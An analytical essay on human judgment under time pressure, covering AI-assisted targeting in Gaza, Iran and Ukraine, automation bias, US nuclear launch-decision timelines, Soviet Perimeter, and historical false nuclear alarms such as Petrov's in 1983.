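A single reviewer who receives 180 targets an hour has 20 seconds for each. According to the Post, the historian Adam Raz calculated that the IDF was hitting about two targets a minute, or 120 an hour, at the height of the bombing. The Post also reported that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in what it called the target factory. If a third were on duty at any time, at most 100 people were reviewing targets.

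| Reviewers on duty | Time for each target at 120 an hour | Days needed to spend an hour on each of 37,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 seconds | 1,542 |
| 10 | 5 minutes | 154 |
| 100 | 50 minutes | 15 |

The true number was probably well below 100, because some soldiers had other work and analysts must also have reviewed targets that nobody bombed. Yet even ten reviewers would have had five minutes for each target. Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas* reproduces a Guardian passage in which an officer described spending 20 seconds on each target and doing "dozens of them every day". Sixty targets at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes. If officers did approve targets this quickly, it was probably mainly because their commanders had decided that a brief check was enough, rather than because time was short.

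Automation bias is also only part of the explanation. Kahn and colleagues distinguish an operator who trusts a machine too much from an organisation whose procedures tell staff to trust it. Outside the Beltway, an American blog, similarly argues that human leaders made the most important decisions, such as bombing suspected militants in their homes and accepting high civilian casualties. A commander who wanted to be more sceptical would have found it difficult because, according to the Post, reports to senior commanders did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources.

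Much less is publicly known about how people reviewed targets in the 2026 US and Israeli war against Iran. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, write that US Central Command made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, which combines image recognition with other data to help identify targets. It gave senior commanders information for a decision in minutes instead of the hours or days it took before, and such software was a key part of how US forces attacked thousands of targets in a short period.

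Before that war, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps had used Maven and 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. If the number of targets were the same, each person would handle about a hundred times as many. People might still exercise as much judgment on each target if the software took over only the searching and copying that had occupied most of the old staff, but they would exercise less if it also took over the checking. Kahn and colleagues do not report how long anyone spent approving an Iranian target. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

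In Ukraine, several programs, including Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, combine data from battlefield sensors and offer recommendations. The Avengers platform, which searches video for Russian targets, feeds into Delta. According to The Cipher Brief, Ukrainian officials say that Avengers filters targets for people to judge and does not replace their judgment. A shortage of munitions may also preserve some deliberation, since an army that can't attack every target on a list has to choose among them. The Cipher Brief names only one example of rubber-stamping, which is Gaza.

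### What could restore judgment

Many people who work on these problems reply that armed forces can correct them with training, better displays, second reviewers and a slower tempo. The evidence is uneven, and little of it comes from combat.

The West Point result suggests that training may help. Cadets learn about AI and about making decisions in war, and they followed bad advice less than half as often as civilians of the same age. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. But cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, so they may have been more careful to begin with. They also took the survey three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar. However, in a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts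 as well as novices, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

After 2003 the Army added situations like the two shootdowns to its Patriot training and taught operators how to question the computer's classification of a track. Hawley thinks the most important change may have been admitting that the system can be wrong. However, the Army did not make the training much longer, and crews still moved on before they became really proficient. Similar errors continued in operational tests, especially when crews met something they had not rehearsed. Training seems to help least with mistakes nobody has anticipated, which are the ones a person is most useful in guarding against.

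Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective display designs prompt users to engage critically with a machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

A display could also hide the computer's identification until the operator has entered one, as the aircraft experiment did. That experiment had no comparison group who saw the AI's answer first, so it can't show how much hiding the answer helps. Doing so may also have a drawback, since people who had committed themselves often refused to give up a wrong answer. No display can help much if the system leaves people nothing to decide. Hawley's main complaint about Patriot's automatic mode is that it gives operators few points at which they can influence an engagement.

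A second reviewer helps if they can find mistakes that the first one missed. Suppose two people each miss 10% of a machine's errors. If their lapses are unrelated, only 1% of the errors get past both, but if the same label on a shared screen misleads them both, 10% still get through. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, which suggests that real reviewers fall somewhere between these extremes.

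Before the war in Gaza, the IDF required at least two independent sources for a target, and then validation by a senior officer and a military lawyer, according to the Post. These checks were more independent than having another analyst look at the same score, although no published error rates show how well they worked. An extra step adds little protection if nobody examines the target. According to Hawley, the standby order for Patriot launchers in 2003 was meant to give commanders a "second look" before any shot, but the battery fired on the F/A-18 without anyone taking that look.

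The evidence for slowing the tempo is less direct. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after the AI's advice in the harder rounds. But those rounds combined a shorter time limit with a better-hidden aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unclear. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force drastically slowed Patriot down by forbidding the batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The batteries shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war, but they also faced no more ballistic missiles, and Hawley thinks waiting for permission would often have taken too long to stop one.

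Strikes planned from a list of suspects leave much more room to slow down, because the analysts are not facing an incoming missile. A suspect may move, but analysts can establish whether he is a militant days before anyone locates him, and leave only the check on who else is in the building for the last minutes. Slowing down does mean fewer strikes. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told the Post that finding and destroying enemy capabilities faster makes a war shorter and less deadly. That could be true of strikes on rocket launchers that would otherwise fire, but it is much less convincing for a low-ranking suspect asleep at home, where an extra hour of checking delays one strike and may show that he should never have been on the list.

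## The minutes available in a nuclear alert

Officers who watch for a nuclear attack have much the same job as a Patriot crew, with long, quiet shifts that could end in a few minutes of urgent judgment. But they are only the first of several people who must act before their country fires back, and the time each person takes leaves less for the next.

### From the first plume to the last silo

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes how the United States would respond to Russian intercontinental missiles, which take about 30 minutes to arrive. Bruce Blair had been a launch officer for the American land-based Minuteman missile and later became a critic of the plans he had trained to carry out.

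| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An American satellite detects a missile's hot exhaust plume and alerts several command centres |
| 4 | Warning officers report no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers call the president and any advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president on the threat and the options |
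| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and warning officers confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president gives an order, and the Pentagon war room checks the president's identity and transmits it |
| 20–22 | Launch crews check the order's codes, unlock their missiles and send the launch signal |
| 22–27 | The American missiles leave their silos |
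| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

This gives the president seven minutes to decide. Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, put it at roughly six, as did President Reagan. Jeffrey Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two to three minutes at best. The estimates may differ partly because of when deliberation can properly begin. A president who starts on satellite evidence alone has the full seven minutes, but waiting for a radar report at minute 15 leaves two.

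Estimates of the later steps agree fairly well. Blair allows five minutes from the decision to the first launch. A 1975 RAND report, described by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the decision. The Congressional Research Service (2024) quotes a faster estimate from Blair, in which the war room acts in "a minute or so" and the missiles fire in two minutes. That would give the president perhaps two more minutes to decide.

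### How satellites and radars confirm each other

A warning satellite detects the heat of a rocket engine, so it sees a missile most clearly while the engine burns. American and Russian long-range solid-fuel missiles burn out in about three minutes, according to *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026). The plume may already be gone by the time the warning officers give their first assessment. Ground radars detect the missile or warhead itself, but only after it has climbed into view, typically 4,000 to 5,000 km away.

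The US military calls this combination "dual phenomenology". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) defines it as drawing on two independent sources that use different physical principles. Sunlight can look like a missile plume to an infrared sensor, but it produces no radar echo, and a radar fault doesn't create a plume. Wright and Fetter (2026) write in *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* that US doctrine allows a launch on warning only if both satellites and radars have detected the attack. This check takes time because the radars report 6 to 11 minutes after the officers' first assessment.

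Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examined a 2011 Strategic Command instruction that newer rules may have replaced. The instruction listed the aurora and solar glare among the things a sensor could mistake for a launch, and stated that no adjustment could eliminate false reports. It required warning of an attack on North America to be unambiguous, but for short-range missiles aimed at troops abroad, commanders had chosen to accept more false reports to get warnings faster.

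The two kinds of warning share satellites and ground stations, and Hayes points out that one fault could affect both. In peacetime, an operator in the short-range system had to take two separate actions to release a report. In a crisis, a site commander could reduce this to one action, which would save a moment but remove a safeguard just when people were most ready to believe a false report.

### Why launch on warning creates a deadline

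The president has to decide by about minute 17 only if silo-based missiles must be launched before Russian warheads can destroy them. With this option, called launch on warning, the warheads would hit empty silos, as the National Security Archive explains. It became practical for the United States in the early 1970s, when new satellites could detect a launch within about a minute, and for the Soviet Union in the early 1980s.

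The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate afterward. Submarines make this possible because an enemy can't easily find them. Even in Blair's timeline for launch on warning, American submarines begin firing only 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, by which time warheads have landed. A country that relied on its submarines could wait to see whether an attack was real.

Retaliating after riding out an attack would still require someone alive to give the order and a way to send it. Blair thought this was the real weakness of riding out an attack. Submarines can last for months, but he expected the American command network to collapse within minutes or hours of a first strike. General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, said that official policy assumed the country could absorb a first wave, but that the operational planners never accepted this. They built a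 process that pushed the president toward launching early.

Supporters of launch on warning argue that it helps to deter an attack. A 2019 Pentagon think tank study, which Blair criticises, found value in the risk that a rushed president might overreact, because this makes Russia less confident that a first strike would work. That benefit arises only if Russia is considering a strike, whereas the danger of acting on a false report is constant. A rushed response to a real but limited attack could also provoke a much larger attack. Blair preferred to work on a command system that could survive an attack.

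### A missile from a nearby submarine

A missile launched from a submarine off the coast may arrive in only 10 to 15 minutes. Wright and Fetter describe a 2005 test in which an American Trident missile flew 2,200 km in 11 to 12 minutes.

The timeline for an intercontinental attack shows how little this leaves:

time to decide = flight time − time to alert and brief the president − time to carry out the order

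In that timeline, it takes ten minutes to finish the briefing and another ten from the decision until the last missile leaves its silo. The United States would therefore need 20 minutes even if the president decided instantly. A submarine-launched missile that reached the silos in 15 minutes would arrive five minutes before the last launch.

If the missile is aimed at Washington instead, the order only has to go out before impact, and sending it takes about three minutes. The president must therefore decide by minute 12 of a 15-minute flight, two minutes after the briefing ends, or by minute 9 of a 12-minute flight, when the briefing is only beginning.

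Officials would no doubt shorten some steps, such as by calling the president sooner. Even so, Blair concluded that missiles from nearby submarines could make launch on warning impossible.

The problem is old. The CIA's *Depressed Trajectories* (1982) judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to fire submarine missiles on low, flattened paths, but might move a few submarines closer to save time. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated that existing submarine missiles on such paths could attack bomber bases up to about 2,000 km away in about the time it takes to launch an intercontinental missile.

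### Who has to approve

The American process follows a consent rule under which several people must act in turn before a launch. In the timeline, nobody calls the president if the warning officers report no confidence in an alert. The launch crews do nothing unless the president gives an order. However, one crew's refusal would not stop the others from launching.

Only the warning officers and the president judge whether an attack is real and calls for a response. After the president decides, the war room and the crews check only that the order is genuine. Blair writes that the defense secretary has no formal role in confirming the order, and that other senior advisers on the call only listen unless the president asks for their views. A false alarm could therefore lead to a launch if both the officers and the president misjudge it, and the president's judgment depends heavily on what the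 officers have reported.

The warning officers have about three minutes. According to Blair, warning crews in two Cold War false alarms took eight minutes to cancel the alert and lost their jobs for being slow. Blair wrote that launch on warning turns people into "virtual automatons". This fairly describes the launch crews, who practised until they could fire within one or two minutes of an order, but it is less true of the warning officers, who can still report that they have no confidence in the sensor data.

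### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so it could retaliate even if an attack had killed its leaders. Perimeter went on duty in 1985. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command systems and described it to the journalist David Hoffman for *The Dead Hand* (2009).

In a crisis, the leadership could activate Perimeter, giving advance permission to launch. A small crew in a deep bunker would then check whether contact with the military leadership had been lost and whether sensors measuring light, radiation and ground shaking showed signs of nuclear explosions. If both were true, the crew could launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles. By Hoffman's account, the Soviet Union also considered a fully automatic version with no crew,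 but rejected it.

As Yarynich described it, Perimeter followed a consent rule, since the command rockets stayed in their silos if the crew did nothing. It is much less clear how free the crew were to refuse. They had a short list of conditions to check, and the people who could have explained the situation would probably have been dead.

Yarynich defended Perimeter by arguing that it made launch on warning less necessary. A Soviet leader who received an uncertain alert could activate the system and wait, knowing that retaliation would still be possible. The United States had addressed the same fear of losing the ability to retaliate by authorising senior officers to launch if nuclear strikes were confirmed and they had lost contact with the president. Blair reports that every president from Eisenhower to Reagan allowed this, and that Bill Clinton ended it around 1993. Both arrangements free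 the president or general secretary from the deadline by passing the decision to someone much lower in the chain of command.

The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. There is no reliable public account of how many people it now involves or what they can decide.

### Gliders and low orbits

A rocket accelerates a hypersonic glider to great speed, and the glider then flies through the upper atmosphere and can turn on the way. *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2021) simulated a glider and a ballistic warhead on identical rockets. Over intercontinental distances, the glider arrived only a little sooner than a warhead on the usual high path and later than one on a flattened path, because air resistance slowed it down. These results give little support to the expectation, shared by many officials and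 journalists, that gliders will cut warning time. The model was based on one experimental American glider, but drag slows any glider.

Satellites would also detect the launch, and could detect the heat of a glider that started at 6 km/s for about 19 minutes of its glide. Ground radars could not detect a low-flying glider until it was within a few hundred kilometres, because it would be below their horizon. At 3 km/s it would cover the last 300 km in 100 seconds. A president who had to wait for radar confirmation would have no time to launch on warning, even though the glider had taken nearly as long to arrive as an ordinary missile.

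Gliders can reduce the time available at shorter ranges. Breaking Defense (2021) points out that American forces now use cruise missiles and aircraft at these ranges, and that both are many times slower than gliders. But Wright and Tracy, in *Hypersonic Weapons*, show that ballistic missiles with manoeuvring warheads can be even faster, so the gain in speed doesn't depend on gliders.

A weapon that travels part of the way round the Earth in a low orbit could shorten the flight further. For an attack on Washington by the closest Russian intercontinental missiles, Wright and Fetter calculate a flight of 30 minutes on the usual path, 21 on a flattened one and 18.5 through low orbit. The time between alerting the president and the explosion would fall from about 20 minutes to 10. If the attacker disguised the attack as a satellite launch, the warning could be less than nine minutes. But no country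 has deployed such a weapon since the 1980s, and it would carry less than half the usual load of warheads.

A country's own sensors can affect its warning time more than any of these weapons. *How US Nuclear Force Modernization Is Undermining Strategic Stability* (Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol, 2017) puts Russia's warning time at 15 minutes or less, half the American figure, because Russia had no working warning satellites and relied on radars. Russia has since launched new satellites.

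### Artificial intelligence in early warning

General Anthony Cotton, while head of Strategic Command, said it would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and would keep a human in the loop, according to the Congressional Research Service. Faster analysis could shorten the three minutes between the satellite's detection and the officers' report, and perhaps some of the briefing. It can't make a missile visible to radar any sooner. So the president would gain a few minutes at most, and only if officials left the saved time for deliberation.

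Some Chinese analysts also expect AI to allow more time for a decision and to help tell real attacks from false alarms. The US Defense Department reported in December 2025 that China has satellites and large radars that could let it fire back before the first warhead explodes. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, found that researchers linked to the Chinese military were using machine learning to combine readings from many sensors into one assessment.

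Combining data can correct for noise in a single sensor, but it may also hide a disagreement between sensors. A score that strongly indicates an attack could come from a satellite and a radar that both detected missiles, or from a very high-confidence satellite detection and a radar that detected nothing. An officer who sees only the score can't tell which. Richter and Tom suggest that a separate algorithm for each type of sensor would be a sign that China keeps the two sources independent. They found little evidence of this in Chinese military writing, though they caution that secrecy makes it hard to be confident about what China does.

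## False nuclear alarms and the people who did not act on them

If a satellite detects missiles but a radar does not, an officer who can see both results has grounds to doubt the alarm. In most of the best-documented false nuclear alarms, someone noticed such a mismatch or something else that did not fit a real attack. Most of the people who made these judgments were officers who could not have started a war, although popular accounts tend to describe one person who refused to start one.

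### October 1960: the moon over Norway

On 5 October 1960 an American radar at Thule, Greenland, indicated that dozens of Soviet missiles were heading for North America, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. The radar was part of a new chain, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, and sent its warnings to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command headquartered in Colorado that watches for attacks on the continent.

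The radar at Thule had picked up the moon as it rose over Norway. The moon is about 384,000 km away, so a radio pulse takes about 2.6 seconds to get there and back, while an echo from a missile 4,000 km away returns in less than 0.03 seconds. The usual explanation is that the radar had sent out many more pulses before the moon's echo arrived, and its computer matched the echo to one of those, which made the moon appear to be only a few thousand kilometres away.

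Radars of this kind could give about 15 minutes' warning, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). NORAD's commander, General Laurence Kuter, was away, so his deputy, Air Marshal Roy Slemon of the Royal Canadian Air Force, had to make the judgment. In *Command and Control* (2013), the journalist Eric Schlosser writes that the warning display had risen to its highest level, which meant a 99.9% certainty of attack. Slemon asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was and learned that he was at the United Nations in New York. Slemon thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack North America while Khrushchev was there, and he did not declare an attack.

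Slemon's question about where Khrushchev was was useful because a fault in the radar or its computer could not have affected the answer, although the answer could not show what the radar had detected.

Accounts differ on how far the alarm went. Gulf News, citing the Union of Concerned Scientists, writes that it put NORAD on its maximum alert level. The National Security Archive, which relies on an official history, Wainstein's *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning* (1975), writes only that people quickly realized the report was false. Both could be right if "maximum" refers to the reading on NORAD's display and not to an order to the forces.

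### How American officers handled doubtful warnings

By the late 1970s the United States had a set procedure for warnings that might be false. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), by two senators who investigated the alarms of 1980, describes it in detail. The procedure involved four command posts: NORAD; the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and a backup in Maryland.

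When a sensor detected something, duty officers at the four posts held a telephone meeting called a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought the threat might be real, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and began measures to help the forces survive. The next level, the missile attack conference, would include the president, but nobody had ever called one by October 1980.

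Most alarms went no further than the lowest level of conference. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences, almost seven a day, and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Only four went on to a threat assessment conference. One of the four concerned real missiles, which a Soviet submarine crew launched near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. The possible path of one missile appeared to reach the United States.

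Another of the four, on 3 October 1979, shows how little time a submarine-launched missile could leave. A radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, detected an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit, and the system reported it as a missile launched off the coast. At four in the morning, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Odom told Brzezinski that the call had made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes" before impact, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

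### November 1979: a simulated attack on real screens

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD showed a massive Soviet attack, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 missiles. The same warning went automatically to Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the false alarm in a memo to President Carter, which survives as an attachment to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

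The attack was a simulation, produced by software that NORAD was using to test its new computers. It reached the live warning system's regular display for reasons that nobody could explain. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats this, but the National Security Archive calls it a distortion.

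NORAD officials had earlier seen the danger of testing on the live system and asked for a separate computer, but did not get the money. After the alarm, the Air Force built a separate test centre for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

The display included more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, some of which might have arrived within minutes. Duty officers at the command posts had to judge whether the missiles were real, so they compared the display with the sensors that were supposed to have supplied its data. The warning satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars showed no submarine missiles. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed such discrepancies in less than a minute, partly because some sensor data reached them without passing through NORAD's computers.

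The officer in charge at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, which concluded that the attack was not real. Brown wrote that this took less than six minutes from the first alarm. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD took eight minutes to assess that no attack was under way. Both times are longer than Odom thought he had in October.

Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off to defend North America. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a converted Boeing 747 from which the president could direct a nuclear war, had also taken off, but without the president.

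Accounts conflict on whether American nuclear forces went on alert. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) reports that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and Gulf News cites a New York Times report that missile bases went on a low-level alert. Brown had the best access to the facts. He also had a reason to be reassuring, but a false statement to the president would have been easy to expose.

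Sources also disagree about whether anyone told President Carter during the alarm. *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, an article by Smith from an American space wing, says that military command centres notified him. This is probably wrong, because Brown wrote that the officers had not needed the conference that includes the president, and Senator Gary Hart later asked NORAD why nobody had informed Carter or Brown at the time.

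The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, read about the alarm in the press, or perhaps already knew of it, and complained to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". American officials replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the reply insulting. Privately, he warned that such alarms were not rare and said his colleagues' complacency about them disturbed him.

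Brown had assured Carter that the same thing could not happen again, because nobody would now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone involved. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that test data nevertheless entered the warning system as real on two consecutive days in March 1980. On the second day the cause was a switch in the wrong position at a satellite ground station in Australia. Under the new precautions, everyone taking part had known about the test for 72 hours and was on an open telephone line, so they recognised the mistake at once.

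### June 1980: a faulty chip

At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, a display at SAC indicated that two submarine-launched missiles were heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and the number soon reached 200. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo Brown sent to Carter four days later, follows the alarm minute by minute. After six minutes, SAC's display began to show 2,020 missiles as detections by the early-warning radars. The Pentagon's display showed nothing until minute 12, when 200 missiles appeared. Soon afterward it showed 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had supposedly already landed.

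A faulty chip, not a sensor, produced these numbers. To check that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. The chip was in the equipment that prepared these messages, and it replaced some of the zeros with twos at random, so 000 could become 002 or 200. The messages had no adequate check for such errors. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its officers never saw the false attack, and they had no display of what they were sending to the other posts.

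Investigators were not entirely certain that the 46-cent chip, the best-known detail of the alarm, had caused it. Brown wrote to Carter in July that they had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

SAC had only minutes to get its bombers away if submarine-launched missiles were coming. Its staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller still ordered the bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines, less than two minutes after the first false number appeared. SAC's rules required this order on any indication of attack, however doubtful, because bombers on the ground are easy targets and crews can easily shut the engines down again.

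According to Hart and Goldwater, the duty officers had three reasons to think the warning was false: no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and people at the command posts were seeing different things. Brown wrote in another memo, *False Missile Alerts* (1980), that the right people recognised the false alarm within two or three minutes.

Ending the alert took much longer. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But such a conference triggers precautions of its own, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared to take off. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, and stayed up for several hours. The president's airborne command post had taxied into position, but the Pentagon's senior watch officer told its crew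 to hold there, according to a White House fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to Brown. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false number appeared, and SAC stood its crews down a minute later.

An early hint of the fault came on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. The fault appeared again on the afternoon of 6 June, when NORAD ran the same equipment in the same way to find the cause. NORAD had already changed the software to catch such errors, but the change did not work in time, and SAC's crews again started their engines. NORAD quickly reported that it had no confidence in the warning, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes. GAO lists the 6 June incident among the threat assessment conferences, but Hart and Goldwater do not, and *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo from the same day, describes it as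 staying below that level.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had "in no way" been close to nuclear war. They were less comfortable about the half hour of confusion, and asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of false data. Brown was more worried in private than in public. He told Carter that the situation was very serious and that the alarms had further weakened his confidence in the computers. He wanted to be "brutally honest internally" and to fix the problem with as little publicity as possible.

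NORAD then gave its officers a display of their outgoing messages and stopped using blank attack warnings to test the lines. SAC told its duty officers that under most conditions they should compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

### Brzezinski's telephone call

Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later became defense secretary, described an American false alarm from these years in a 1996 memoir, which the National Security Archive quotes. He was recalling what Brzezinski had told him. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide, and before calling Carter he asked Odom to confirm the launch. Odom rang back to report 2,200 missiles. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom rang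 a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no launches.

Gates's explanation that somebody had put exercise tapes into the computer suggests that the call came in November 1979, the date many accounts give. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980, but a version of the same article on Global Issues seems to place it in 1979.

The June 1980 alarm fits better. It began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, and the number 2,200 contains only twos and zeros, like the numbers the faulty chip produced. Odom also wrote about listening to an "eerie" warning conference that night. The figure of 250 doesn't fit, but Gates was retelling someone else's memory many years later.

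If the call did take place in June, the command posts had already begun to doubt the warning while Brzezinski was preparing to recommend retaliation. Brown wrote that duty officers recognised the false alarm within three minutes, but Brzezinski apparently learned of it only from Odom's third call.

### September 1983: five missiles on a Soviet screen

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's warning satellites reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then reported four more launches. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of Serpukhov-15, the bunker south of Moscow that received the satellites' data.

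The report came at a bad time. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier (*Nuclear false alarm*, Physics Today, 2016). The United States was preparing to put new missiles in Europe, and NATO was organising a military exercise (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that some senior Soviet officials feared the West would use an exercise as cover for a first strike.

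The satellites, called Oko, viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rising plume would stand out against dark space. That night, sunlight reflected off cloud tops into the sensors, and the computer identified the bright spots as missiles.

Petrov's job was to judge the warning and report it to his superiors, and he could use only part of the missiles' half-hour flight to do so. He reported a false alarm. He had no authority to launch anything, so this was not a refusal to retaliate. In an interview published in 1999, he told David Hoffman of The Washington Post that he decided within about five minutes, with a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other.

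Petrov gave Hoffman several reasons. He had learned to expect a massive first strike, and "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". The ground radars showed nothing. He had a gut feeling that something was wrong, and he did not fully trust the satellite system, which was still new. In *The Dead Hand*, Hoffman adds that the specialists who watched the satellite's picture directly had not seen a missile plume.

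Petrov's reasoning that five missiles were too few for a real attack depended on Soviet assumptions about how the United States would attack, much as Slemon's reasoning depended on Khrushchev being in New York. Petrov would have been wrong if the United States had fired a few missiles to destroy the Soviet leadership. The lack of radar detections was weaker evidence than it sounds, because the radars could not have detected even real missiles within five minutes. The missing plume was probably his best technical evidence, though it came from the same satellite as the alarm. Petrov said in later interviews that he had never been certain and had thought the chances of a real attack were about even.

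Accounts also differ about what Petrov did with the warning. NTI's *Russian systems show several missiles inbound from the United States* says he decided not to report it to his superiors, and Global Issues says he defied protocol by not passing it on. Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, writes that it was his job to alert them. But Petrov told Hoffman that he did report to them, and that he told them the alarm was false. He also said that the system had already alerted the General Staff automatically because the launches came so close together. If so, he could not have kept the warning from them and could only tell them not to believe it.

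Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that the protocol required a decision based on the computer's readings, which gave the attack alert the highest level of reliability. By that account, he made the required report but departed from the rule for deciding what it should contain. He also said that no rule limited how long he could think before reporting.

Petrov received neither a reward nor a serious punishment at the time. Colonel General Yury Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile-warning and missile-defence forces, heard Petrov's first report and made the episode public in memoirs in the 1990s. Votintsev said that the authorities had noted Petrov's correct actions. Petrov remembered that Votintsev praised him at first but that investigators then criticised him for not keeping his log during the alarm.

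When Petrov received an award at the United Nations in 2006, the Russian mission there denied that one officer could have started or prevented a nuclear war. It said that a decision to retaliate required confirmation from several systems, including satellites and ground radars. That was presumably the official procedure, but we can't infer from it how Soviet leaders would have acted on a confident report of an attack in a month when some of them were expecting one.

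### January 1995: a research rocket from Norway

On 25 January 1995 a Russian early-warning radar on the Kola Peninsula, in the far north-west, detected a large rocket climbing from the direction of the Norwegian Sea. It looked like a missile from an American Trident submarine. Russian planners had long worried that a war might begin with just one missile, which would explode high above the country and blind its radars before the main attack.

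The rocket was a Black Brant XII, which Norwegian and American scientists had launched from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia and other countries about the launch weeks in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar operators. The rocket was also bigger and flew higher than earlier ones from the same site.

A Trident missile from those waters could have reached Moscow in roughly 10 to 15 minutes. The radar crew reported the rocket, and the warning went up to President Boris Yeltsin, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Each had a Cheget, a briefcase that connects its holder to the nuclear command system. If the usual account is right, this is the only one of the five alarms that was still unresolved when it reached a national leader who could have authorised a launch.

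Officers followed the rocket's path until they could tell that it was not heading for Russia, and Russia launched no missiles. The rocket came down near Spitsbergen, in the Arctic, about 24 minutes after launch. Geoffrey Forden, a physicist who has studied Russian early warning, has suggested that the remaining Oko satellites also helped, because they could show that no missiles had left the American silos.

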